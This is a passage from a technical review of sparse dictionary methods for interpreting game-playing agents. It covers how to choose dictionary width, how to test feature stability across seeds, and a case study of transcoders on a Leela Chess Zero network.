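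A count of the features that really exist should stay about the same when the dictionary's width changes. DuPlessie reports only one width, but in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries with between about 16,000 and 1 million features on the same layer of a language model. Before they changed the training method, 87% of the features at the largest width were dead. The remaining 130,000 or so live features were roughly eight times as many as the narrowest dictionary had in total, so the live count must have grown with the width.

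The number of live features also depends on the training method. Wang and colleagues reduced the share of dead features at the largest width to below 1% by choosing better starting directions and a different optimiser. DuPlessie describes no auxiliary loss or other method of reviving dead features, so the Ms. Pac-Man counts might rise considerably with one. However, Wang and colleagues found that features revived by an auxiliary loss contributed little to reconstruction, which gives some support to DuPlessie's view that extra features may be unhelpful.

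Feature 63 is a more specific problem because it is active in two different situations, which together make up 0.56% of frames. In the more common one, it encourages the agent to go up and right towards a power-up. In the other, it encourages moving right and discourages turning left, which may help the agent eat a ghost. If the dictionary had found the true features, these would presumably be separate. DuPlessie points out that a lack of space can't explain why they were combined, because more than 1,400 dictionary entries were dead.

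Training may have become stuck, as in the two-entry example by Tang and colleagues, where one entry has two meanings and the other is dead. Feature 63 fits that pattern, although it may have a different cause. If training often gets stuck like this, the live count is too low and the dead features are partly a failure of optimisation.

Another explanation is that many of the agent's own units may be inactive. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that more and more units in deep Q-networks become inactive as the networks learn to play Atari games. The paper attributes this mainly to training targets that keep changing because they depend on the network's own value estimates. Inactive units also increased in an image classifier when the researchers kept shuffling its labels, but not when the labels stayed fixed. Resetting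 inactive units during training improved the agents' scores.

Inactive units reduce the number of directions in which the activation can vary. One measure of this number is the *effective rank*:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the recorded activations as a share of the total. Each singular value measures how much the activations vary along one main direction. Three directions with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an effective rank of only 1.9. Wang and colleagues found that language-model layers with a lower effective rank had more dead features, but they did not establish the cause.

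A damaged agent could therefore have both a low score and few live features, whether or not there is a true number of features. Agents that play poorly may also die before they reach the situations that would activate other features. Neither explanation accounts for the low scores of agents with many live features. One could test both by measuring the effective rank of each agent's layer and counting live features on a shared set of frames from all 24 agents.

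### Fidelity measured in return

Since neither the reconstruction error nor the live count can settle the width, the agent's performance has to be part of the test. The researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction at every step and lets the agent play complete episodes. The result can be expressed as

fidelity = (R_dictionary − R_baseline) / (R_agent − R_baseline)

where each R is an average return. The baseline is the return when the layer always outputs its average activation. If the agent scores 2,000 points normally, 1,800 with the dictionary and 300 at the baseline, fidelity is 1,500/1,700, or 88%.

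A weak baseline can make a poor dictionary look excellent. Gao and colleagues report that their largest dictionary recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance relative to setting the activation to zero, but GPT-4 with that dictionary predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. Zeroing the activation did so much damage that almost any dictionary would have scored well by comparison. An agent running with a dictionary could similarly be compared with checkpoints saved during its training. Knowing that it plays about as well as the checkpoint from halfway through training is more informative than knowing that fidelity is 88%.

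Return also captures how small errors accumulate. If the reconstruction changes 1% of decisions independently, an episode of 500 decisions has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one change. Many changes will be harmless, but one may take the agent to a state that the dictionary reconstructs badly, causing further errors. A test on saved activations misses these errors because it doesn't include such states.

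On average, reconstruction error is still a useful guide. At a fixed sparsity level, Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between a dictionary's error and how much it worsened the language model's predictions. However, the average error can hide the loss of a rare but decisive feature. Suppose a drone's episodes last 1,000 frames, and a collision warning of strength 1 appears on a single frame in one episode out of ten. Without a feature for the warning, the average squared error rises by only 0.0001. If the drone then crashes in those episodes and its return falls from 100 to 0, the average return across all episodes falls to 90.

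Even with return, this effect is detectable only over enough episodes. The returns in this example have a standard deviation of 30, so the average over ten episodes has a standard error of 9.5, about as large as the effect. With 100 episodes, the standard error is 3. For rarer events, it is more efficient to start many episodes just before the dangerous moment and report their results separately.

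With enough active features, a dictionary can reconstruct almost any activation, including all the information the agent needs, even if its individual features mix concepts. A drop in return when the agent runs on reconstructed activations can therefore rule out a dictionary, but choosing among dictionaries that preserve return requires testing whether their features are interpretable.

### A procedure for choosing

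The following procedure uses a layer with 512 units as an example:

1. Fix the layer and the rollouts, and keep some episodes for testing. Use an auxiliary loss or another remedy for dead features from the start, because otherwise a comparison of widths may mostly measure how many features die.
2. Train dictionaries with 2,048 features and sparsity levels of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. Discard levels at which the overlap between live features rises steeply, and keep two or three of the others.
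3. At each remaining level, train widths of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, with at least three random seeds. With three levels, this makes 45 dictionaries. Whether different seeds learn the same features is a separate test.
4. Plot the number of live features, the reconstruction error on test episodes and the fidelity in return against width, with the spread between seeds.
5. Choose a downstream test that matches the purpose of the dictionary, such as recognising a concept or changing a decision. Stop at the smallest width beyond which doubling improves neither this test nor the return by more than the spread between seeds.
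6. Try neighbouring sparsity levels again at the chosen width, because the best level may have changed.

The plots can also help to diagnose a problem:

| Pattern | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The live count stops growing while the return is still poor | Training is stuck, or the rollouts lack important states | Different starting directions, or more varied rollouts |
| The error falls but the return and the downstream test do not improve | Extra features cover common continuous quantities more finely | Look for nearly parallel directions, and keep the narrower dictionary |
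| The error is low and the return is poor | A rare, decisive feature is missing | Measure the error just before failures, and give those frames more weight |
| The return is good but features miss obvious examples of their concepts | Splitting or absorption | Score groups of features, and try a narrower dictionary or more active features |

The same sweep would test DuPlessie's suggestion that Ms. Pac-Man has a true number of features. With a remedy for dead features in place, the suggestion would be much more convincing if the live count and the return both levelled off beyond the same width. If the live count kept rising with width while the return stayed the same, the original 307 to 614 live features would reflect the dictionaries more than the game.

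## Testing whether the features are reliable

The sweep in the previous section trains several seeds at each width, and their returns may agree closely. That doesn't establish that the seeds learned the same features, or that any feature means what its label suggests. These are separate questions, and a feature can pass one test and fail another:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the feature reappear? | Retrain the dictionary from another seed and look for a matching feature |
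| Does it beat a random baseline? | Compare its scores with those of a dictionary that has random parts, or of one trained on an untrained agent |
| Does its label predict when it is active? | Fix the label, then score it on new episodes |
| Does it keep its meaning elsewhere? | Repeat the scoring on new levels or against new opponents |

### Matching features across seeds

Features have no natural order, so feature 5 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 900 in another. Researchers usually pair them by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Suppose that a second dictionary for the charger robot has the directions B1, B2 and B3. These are their similarities to the original features:

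| Original feature | B1 (−0.8, −0.6) | B2 (0.96, 0.28) | B3 (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger far to the east (1, 0) | −0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Wall to the east (0, 1) | −0.60 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Charger in the next cell (−0.6, −0.8) | 0.96 | −0.80 | −0.96 |

The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs the far charger with B2, the wall with B3 and the near charger with B1, for a total of 2.52. The two charger features meet the similarity threshold of 0.7, so they count as reappearing. The wall feature falls below the threshold, even though the average similarity across the three pairs is 0.84.

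A simpler method matches each feature to its nearest neighbour, even if several features share the same one. B3's nearest neighbour is the far charger, at 0.80, so by this method B3 has a match in the original dictionary. One-to-one matching pairs B3 with the wall, at only 0.60.

The right threshold also depends on the layer. In two dimensions, about a quarter of random pairs of directions exceed 0.7, but in a layer with hundreds of units almost none do. Some agents have small layers, or activations that vary along only a few directions, so it helps to measure how often random directions with the same covariance as the activations would match.

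### How many features reappear

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP sublayer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same data in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired features across the two SAEs, once by encoder row and once by decoder direction. They used a strict criterion, counting a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7.

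The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On a larger model, Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Wider SAEs and those with more active features overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was labeled as responding to definite articles and other words common in legal language, and this label scored 0.91 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a feature will reappear.

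Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar decoder direction. This chance averaged about 75%. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

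Part of the difference may come from ignoring the encoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied both criteria to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of features had a close decoder match in an SAE trained with another seed, but under 2% met the strict criterion. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the matching rule is reported with it.

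Feature reliability also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million language-model activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Even 5 million activations gave nearly the same reconstruction quality as the reference. For one BatchTopK dictionary, however, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million activations, and 29% did at 50 million.

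An agent's return may therefore level off long before the features in its dictionary become stable. But more data may never make all the features stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features stopped falling at about 8%, even with 10 billion training examples.

*Beyond Task Success* reports that SAEs trained on robot policies with five different seeds learned some features whose activity over time was similar across seeds. This is weak evidence of stability, because the paper shows only the five most consistent features on a single rollout. It doesn't show what share of the dictionary would reappear with a new seed.

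### Why identical data can give different features

The December 2025 theory by Tang and colleagues offers a partial explanation. They prove that training can get stuck in many places besides their two-entry example. They consider patterns in which the true features are sorted into groups and one dictionary entry is active for each group. If an encoder can produce such a pattern and some group contains at least two features, the pattern has a *spurious partial minimum*, where the loss is above zero but small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce it.

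There are 115,975 ways to sort ten features into groups, and only one keeps every feature separate. An encoder may be unable to produce many of these groupings, but training with different seeds could plausibly produce different ones. Tang and colleagues also show that hierarchies of concepts, such as "dog" and its breeds, allow patterns with absorption.

Their proofs use a simplified loss that treats features one at a time. This is guaranteed to be a good approximation only if each of the n features is active on at most 1/n of inputs. Their own artificial benchmark breaks this condition, since its 1,000 features can each be active 1% of the time, ten times the limit. An agent's position, speed and surroundings matter together on nearly every frame, so the theory explains how different seeds can produce different features but can't predict how often they will.

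### Retraining the agent

A claim such as "agents trained on this game represent nearby enemies" concerns more than one network, so testing it requires retraining the agent as well as the dictionary. Retraining the agent also changes its policy, so one agent may follow the walls while another crosses the open floor. A feature missing from the second dictionary may have at least three causes: dictionary training converged to a different solution, the rollouts contained different states, or the second agent does not use the concept.

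One way to separate these causes is to train three agents and three dictionaries for each agent. Dictionaries trained on the same agent and the same rollouts differ only in their seed, so any differences between their features come from the seed.

Cosine similarity can't match features between agents, because unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another. The researcher can instead run both networks on a shared set of states and correlate their feature activations. The set should include states from both agents' rollouts, and whole episodes if the agents have memory. The researcher should use the same measure to compare dictionaries trained on the same agent. If 60% of features have a close match in another dictionary for the same agent, but only 35% have one in a dictionary for a different agent, retraining the agent accounts for much of the disagreement, even on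 identical states.

The closest published design is in *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains several networks to solve each differential equation and three SAEs on each network. Matched directions from different SAE seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were remained stable when the networks were retrained. Conclusions about a whole dictionary can therefore be more reproducible than its individual features. Separately trained agents may resemble each other less than these networks do, because an equation determines the correct solution, whereas two different policies can earn the same return. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four retrained Sokoban agents.

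### Comparing with random baselines

A feature that reappears may still be no more useful than a random direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had the correct width and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the three other types recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common features.

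The team then compared ordinary SAEs on a language model, Gemma-2-2B, with three restricted versions:

- A *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A *frozen encoder* keeps its random weights, so only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* can change each direction, but its cosine similarity to the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

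These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting a concept from one feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing one fact without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer would typically have a similarity of about 0.09 to that feature. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner baseline, and ordinary training clearly beats it on two measures. With the decoder frozen, the variance explained by a JumpReLU SAE fell from 85%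 to 58%, and BatchTopK's editing scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But when the task was to detect a concept from a single feature, both versions of BatchTopK scored 0.70 at one sparsity level, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that the directions are meaningful.

Another baseline trains the dictionary normally, but on a network with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with SAEs on GPT-2. Some features still received high interpretability scores, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, so the seed test revealed a problem that the interpretability scores did not.

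An untrained agent is an equally useful control, because even layers with random weights pass on some information about walls or pieces. It should receive the states that the trained agent visited. If it chose its own actions, it would play badly and reach different states, so differences in the features could come from the states instead of the training.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Differences as small as 0.03 also raise the question of how noisy the scores are. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for language-model dictionaries. The first check ran each measure five times on the same dictionary, changing only the measure's random seed. If the five scores have standard deviation s, two single scores must differ by about

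2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts from one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Detecting concepts from one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Predicting activity from a feature's label | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
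| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SCR measures whether ablating features removes a misleading association from a classifier, and TPP measures whether ablating them damages one classifier more than related ones. By these standards, the 0.03 gap that Korznikov and colleagues found in concept detection could be noise, while the gap they found in interpretability is probably real but small.

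Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features to test whether the measures were accurate as well as repeatable. When SCR ablated 500 features, its scores correlated at −0.64 with how well the SAEs recovered the true directions. Even with 10 features, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On a real language model, SCR and TPP scores with 500 features both fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

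Concept detection did better, with a correlation of 0.70 for single features. But when the test allowed 16 features, almost every trained SAE scored above 99%, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The last check compared four variants of one architecture, with three training seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores could confidently distinguish the variants, and 4 of those 7 were basic reconstruction measures. On several other scores, the best variant was different for each seed. Researchers who invent a score for an agent's dictionary should run similar checks by repeating it on another sample of episodes, trying it on a deliberately damaged dictionary, and confirming that it improves during training.

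### Free labels from the simulator

Concepts are much easier to label for simulated agents than for language models, because a simulator stores the exact position, speed and contacts of every object. A few lines of code can label each frame with a concept such as "obstacle within one metre". The labels can also cover things outside the camera's view and, once the episode is over, what happened after each frame.

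Karvonen and colleagues labelled their chess and Othello positions in this way in 2024. Their score for the single best feature per fact is called *coverage*:

coverage = average over facts g of max F1(fᵢ > t × the maximum of fᵢ, g)

where the maximum F1 is over all features i and ten thresholds t between 0 and 0.9. The nAUC for the Game of Hidden Rules and rule-based checks of chess features are later relatives of this measure.

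Coverage and the score for groups of features both detected differences that earlier measures missed. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on sparsity and on how well the network predicted moves, but the wider ones scored higher on the board-based measures. The results also depended on how the facts were worded, because features usually tracked "my king" rather than "the white king". The team therefore used only positions before White's moves, since mixing both players' moves could have made accurate features look unreliable.

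Coverage needs a baseline because it takes the best of thousands of features. In Othello, an SAE trained on a random network had a coverage of 0.27, compared with 0.52 for the trained network. Picking the best feature inflates the score more when the sample is small. Suppose each of 2,048 features has a 50% chance of being active in each of ten episodes. On average, two of them will match any given yes-or-no label in all ten episodes by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the feature, label and threshold on one set of episodes and score them on another.

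The new episodes should include weak activations, because people often write labels after seeing only the strongest ones. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested public SAEs for Llama 3.1 and found unexpected activations like the one in the title. They also had trouble telling features with similar themes apart. Under their working definition, an interpretable feature must respond reliably to a concept, and editing the feature must change the concept's role in the output. Simulator labels can test only the first requirement.

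### When a wrong label scores well

Game variables are often correlated, partly because of the agent's own policy. For example, a drone that slows down near obstacles might produce these 10,000 frames:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle near | 950 | 50 |
| No obstacle near | 150 | 8,850 |

Suppose a feature is active on all 1,100 slow frames and no others, and 950 of the 1,000 frames with an obstacle near are slow. If a researcher labels the feature "obstacle near", the label is wrong but still scores well, with a precision of 950/1,100 = 0.86, a recall of 950/1,000 = 0.95 and an F1 of 0.90.

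The mistake shows in the 200 frames where the variables disagree. The feature is active on all 150 slow frames without an obstacle and on none of the 50 fast frames near one. Tan and colleagues found a feature that is active when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. They could test it in a similar way by checking its activity on other moves that involve either the circle or the bucket.

A simulator can also create more of these frames, for instance by starting the drone at rest in open air or at full speed beside a wall. Zhao points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together. If the variables always change together in the training rollouts, the dictionary may therefore have one entry for both. Better labels won't fix this, so the researcher has to add rollouts that separate the variables and retrain the dictionary.

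### New levels and opponents

There is little evidence that features keep their meaning in new situations. Ahmed and colleagues report that many features in their dictionary for a robot policy keep one meaning on episodes outside the dictionary's training data. This is encouraging, but new episodes are a weaker test than new kinds of level.

The stronger test is to keep the dictionary, labels and thresholds fixed and score them on levels that were not in the training rollouts. Precision can be misleading here because it depends on how common the concept is, so it is better to compare how often the feature is active on frames with the concept and on frames without it. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of frames with an enemy and 1% of frames without one. If enemies appear on 10% of frames, its precision is 0.91. On new levels where enemies appear on 1% of frames, its precision falls to 0.48,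 even though both activation rates are the same as before.

If those rates change, the reconstruction error can help explain why. A much larger error suggests that the dictionary doesn't cover the new activations. If the error stays similar, the feature may have tracked something that merely accompanied the concept on the old levels, as the end of the level accompanied the coin in CoinRun.

If an agent has no memory, changing the opponent does not change its activations in a given position. A new opponent can change only which positions arise and whether a label about the future is correct. Suppose a feature labelled "the opponent will attack" is active in positions from which the training opponent attacks 90% of the time. The researcher can save those positions and let another opponent continue from them. If the new opponent attacks only 20% of the time, the feature probably represents the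 formation of pieces, not the coming attack. An agent with memory may also track the opponent's habits, so testing it requires replaying the earlier moves as well.

### Making dictionaries more stable

The type of SAE has a large effect on seed stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same GPT-2 layer with the same number of features:

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
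|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

JumpReLU is a reasonable compromise here because it has a third as many unstable features as TopK and almost the same reconstruction quality. But stability alone is a poor way to choose a type, since TopK recovered far more of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

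Jedryszek and Crook instead penalised large weights in TopK SAEs for a small language model. The share of live features that strictly matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at their main sparsity level, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of matching features rose much less, from under 330 to about 600. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%, but these trials left out the 115 of 300 sampled features that lacked a valid explanation. If steering had failed on all of those, the rate would have been 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features, which a narrower ordinary dictionary might also provide.

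*Aligned Training* (2026) keeps the dot product of each feature's encoder row and decoder direction at 1, which made dictionaries from different seeds more similar. Tang and colleagues use *feature anchoring*, which holds some features close to known directions. On their artificial benchmark, this raised TopK's recovery of the other features from 84.9% to 87.6%. For an agent, the anchors could be average activations on frames with a particular simulator label. A match between an anchored feature and its label would then not be evidence that the dictionary learned the concept on its own, because the label was used to set the anchor.

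For small agents, it may be most practical to train several dictionaries and combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear and briefly trained the combined dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. However, unstable features tend to be rarer, active on 0.18% of inputs on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Selecting for stability could therefore remove a feature for imminent collisions, so researchers should separately check features that predict rare failures.

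### When an unstable dictionary is still useful

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, two dictionaries can contain different features and both be valid partial descriptions.

Suppose an agent represents a drone's horizontal velocity in a plane. One dictionary has features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each dictionary can reconstruct any velocity with at most two active features. No feature in one has a similarity above 0.5 to any feature in the other, so every feature fails the seed test even though both dictionaries contain the same information.

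Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. Unstable features were concentrated in a smaller set of dimensions, which was similar across seeds. In an artificial test, 80 features with independent directions reappeared almost every time, while 20 features that shared a plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. They did not show that every unstable feature has this cause.

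How stable features need to be across seeds depends on what a researcher uses them for. A collision alarm can rely on a feature that no other seed finds, as long as it predicts collisions in new episodes better than a random baseline. To claim that the agent represents velocity, a researcher needs to show that different dictionaries give the same information about velocity, even if they divide it among features differently. The same feature needs to reappear across seeds only for a more specific claim, such as that the agent has a distinct feature for 120 degrees.

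## Transcoders on a grandmaster-level chess network

Chess makes it easier to test edits to a strong agent's features, because an experimenter can remove one piece and check whether switching off the matching feature has the same effect. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026) is the most complete dictionary analysis of a strong game-playing network. Lin, Jin and colleagues trained sparse replacements for every MLP and attention sublayer of a network from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess engine, and used them to trace how the network chooses a move.

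### How the network learned to play

Lc0 follows the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its network has a policy output, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value output, which predicts the result of the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the network is trained. When the engine plays itself, a tree search explores possible continuations, with more visits to moves that the policy rates as probable or that lead to positions with a high value. The engine then plays the most visited move. The network is trained to match its policy to each move's share of the visits and its value to the final result. If a search makes 600 visits and 450 go to one move, the policy's target for that move is 0.75. The policy thus learns to predict the outcome of the search without running it.

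Lin and colleagues studied only the policy of one network, BT4, without search. BT4 has 191 million weights, and Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that its raw policy is 270 Elo points above the project's best convolutional network. BT4 may never have learned from its own games. *Chessformer* describes training a network of the same size and design on stored games from an earlier reinforcement learning run, so that network learned to imitate an older agent's searches.

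Without search, BT4 solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles, and won all five games against a player rated above 2100. An engine using the same weights with search lost a 100-game computer championship final to another engine, Stockfish, with 17 wins, 52 draws and 31 losses according to the Lc0 project.

The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. A square's input records which piece stands there now and which stood there on each of the last seven turns. The network turns each square's input into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which passes through 15 layers. The policy calculates a move's score using only the vectors of the squares where the piece starts and lands.

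A feature in this network therefore has a location as well as a strength. A feature for "defended by a rook" can be active on g7 and inactive on h7, and an experimenter can edit it on one square without changing it on the others.

### A dictionary for every sublayer

For the MLP sublayers, Lin and colleagues used TopK transcoders. For attention, they used *low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa. A Lorsa feature reads one number vⱼ from each square j and adds these numbers up, using its own attention weights A:

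zᵢ = Aᵢ,₁v₁ + Aᵢ,₂v₂ + … + Aᵢ,₆₄v₆₄

The result zᵢ is the feature's strength on square i, and the feature's output there is zᵢ times a fixed direction. Only the strongest features on each square contribute to the output. Suppose a feature on h7 reads a value of 2 from d3 with weight 0.8 and a value of 0.5 from g8 with weight 0.2. Its strength on h7 is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7, of which 1.6 comes from d3. A transcoder can't provide this breakdown by square, because an MLP sublayer processes each square separately.

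Each dictionary has 16,384 features, 16 times the width of the activation, with 30 active on each square. There are two dictionaries in each of 15 layers, for a total of 491,520 features. A single position produces 57,600 feature activations, counting each square separately.

The training data were 800 million square vectors from human games on Lichess rather than from the agent's own rollouts. This amounts to 12.5 million positions if every square of each position was included. People often blunder into simple tactics, so their games probably contain more examples of one-move threats than games between strong engines do. However, the dictionaries may lack features for situations that arise only when both sides play at BT4's level.

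The average reconstruction error was below 30% of the average size of the sublayer's output, and every dictionary explained more than 60% of the variance. The attention dictionaries in the middle layers were the weakest. If a dictionary had exactly 30% error and 60% explained variance, always predicting the average output would give an error of about 47%, so the 30% would be less impressive than it sounds. Lin and colleagues report no puzzle scores with the replacements running in place of the original sublayers, so how well the dictionaries preserve the network's play is unknown. Their edits act on the original activations, but up to 40% of the variance in some sublayers may influence the choice of move without appearing in any explanation.

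### Ratings by players and tests by rule

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features and neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistently they activated, without knowing which were transcoder features and which were neurons. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. The Lorsa score is probably too low because the players did not see which squares each feature drew on. The players also rated the dictionary features as more complex than the neurons, so the higher consistency does not just reflect simpler concepts.

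Lin and colleagues then wrote a rule for each of a selection of features and compared it with the squares on which the feature was active. These are some of the results:

| What the rule tests | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight is on the square | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A pawn can capture an opponent's piece there | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The queen or a rook can give check there | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
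| An opponent's rook defends the square along its rank | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The square has the same colour as the king's square | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
| The network's preferred move starts there | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The feature in the last row is active on only about 17 of every 1,000 squares from which the preferred move starts. Lin and colleagues plausibly attribute such low recall to feature splitting or absorption, in which case the rule covers more than the feature represents. "Start of the move" is usually true when the feature is active, but ablating the feature would leave the network's representation of most starting squares intact.

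Precision also has to be compared with what a random feature would score. Half of all squares have the same colour as the king's square, so a random feature would have a precision of about 50% on that rule. Squares where a queen can give check are much rarer, which makes 64.5% more impressive. However, the paper labels that feature as a target for checkmate, and the rule tests only for check. The scores also ignore activations below 10% of a feature's maximum, so they provide little information about what weak activations mean.

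### A mate that the network misses

The main case study is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+). BT4 ranks a pawn capture, fxg7+, first at 35.8%, ahead of the mate at 28.8% and another queen capture, Qxd7, at 26.1%. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, so this failure is unusual, and its causes may not be typical of how the network selects moves.

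The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen when it lands on h7. Lin and colleagues found three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Setting their attention weights between those two squares to zero lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 23.35%, a small effect in the expected direction.

They then used a stronger edit, which adds α times the feature's current contribution to the activation. Ordinary ablation is the case α = −1. Setting α = −2 reverses the sign of the contribution, and doing this to all three features lowered the probability of the mate to 0.7%.

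The lower figure is weaker evidence, even though the effect is much larger. Zero is a natural value for a feature, since most features are inactive on most squares, but a reversed bishop signal may never occur on a real board, so the network's response to it may have little to do with bishops. If the stronger edit had doubled the mask's effect on the log-odds of the move, the probability would have been about 19%. The much larger fall could mean that the features carry important information from squares other than d3, or that the reversed signal disrupted later layers. Removing all three features exactly once would help to separate these explanations, but the paper does not report that result.

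Lin and colleagues defend the stronger edit in two ways. The three features write in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, so other layers may carry copies of the same signal, and removing it twice may compensate for them. They also varied α from −2 to 2 for ten features in each of 100 positions. The average absolute correlation between α and the change in a move's probability was 0.96, which suggests a nearly linear response. But those tests changed one feature at a time, so they don't show that the response stays linear when three similar features change together and almost eliminate a move.

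Another edit changed the feature for squares that a rook defends. Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 if a black knight on g7 were not in the way, so the feature is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its strength from g7 to h7 lowered the probability of the mate to 9.32%. Several later features for attacks on h7 switched off, and one for a mating square fell by 31.5%. These changes make sense because a rook that could recapture on h7 would prevent the mate.

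### Comparing an edit with a change to the board

White's own pawn on g2 has no obvious role in the mate, but taking it off the board makes BT4 choose the mate with confidence. A transcoder feature in layer 0 detects the player's own pawns. Ablating it on g2, with the pawn still on the board, has almost the same effect:

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature ablated on g2 |
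|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (mate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

This is the best check of an edit in the study. The board without the pawn is an ordinary input, so the network's response to it can't be an artefact of unnatural activations. It also provides a numerical prediction for every move, independent of the dictionary. An edit that only disrupted the network could lower the probability of fxg7+, but it would be unlikely to reproduce all three probabilities. The ablation covers 98% of the difference in move probabilities between the original position and the position without the pawn, summed over the three moves.

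The agreement shows that this feature carries nearly all the information about the pawn that matters here, but it is weaker evidence about how the network reasons. The feature is in the first layer and matches "own pawn" perfectly, so ablating it is close to deleting the pawn from the input. A similar match for a tactical feature in layer 10 would be much more surprising.

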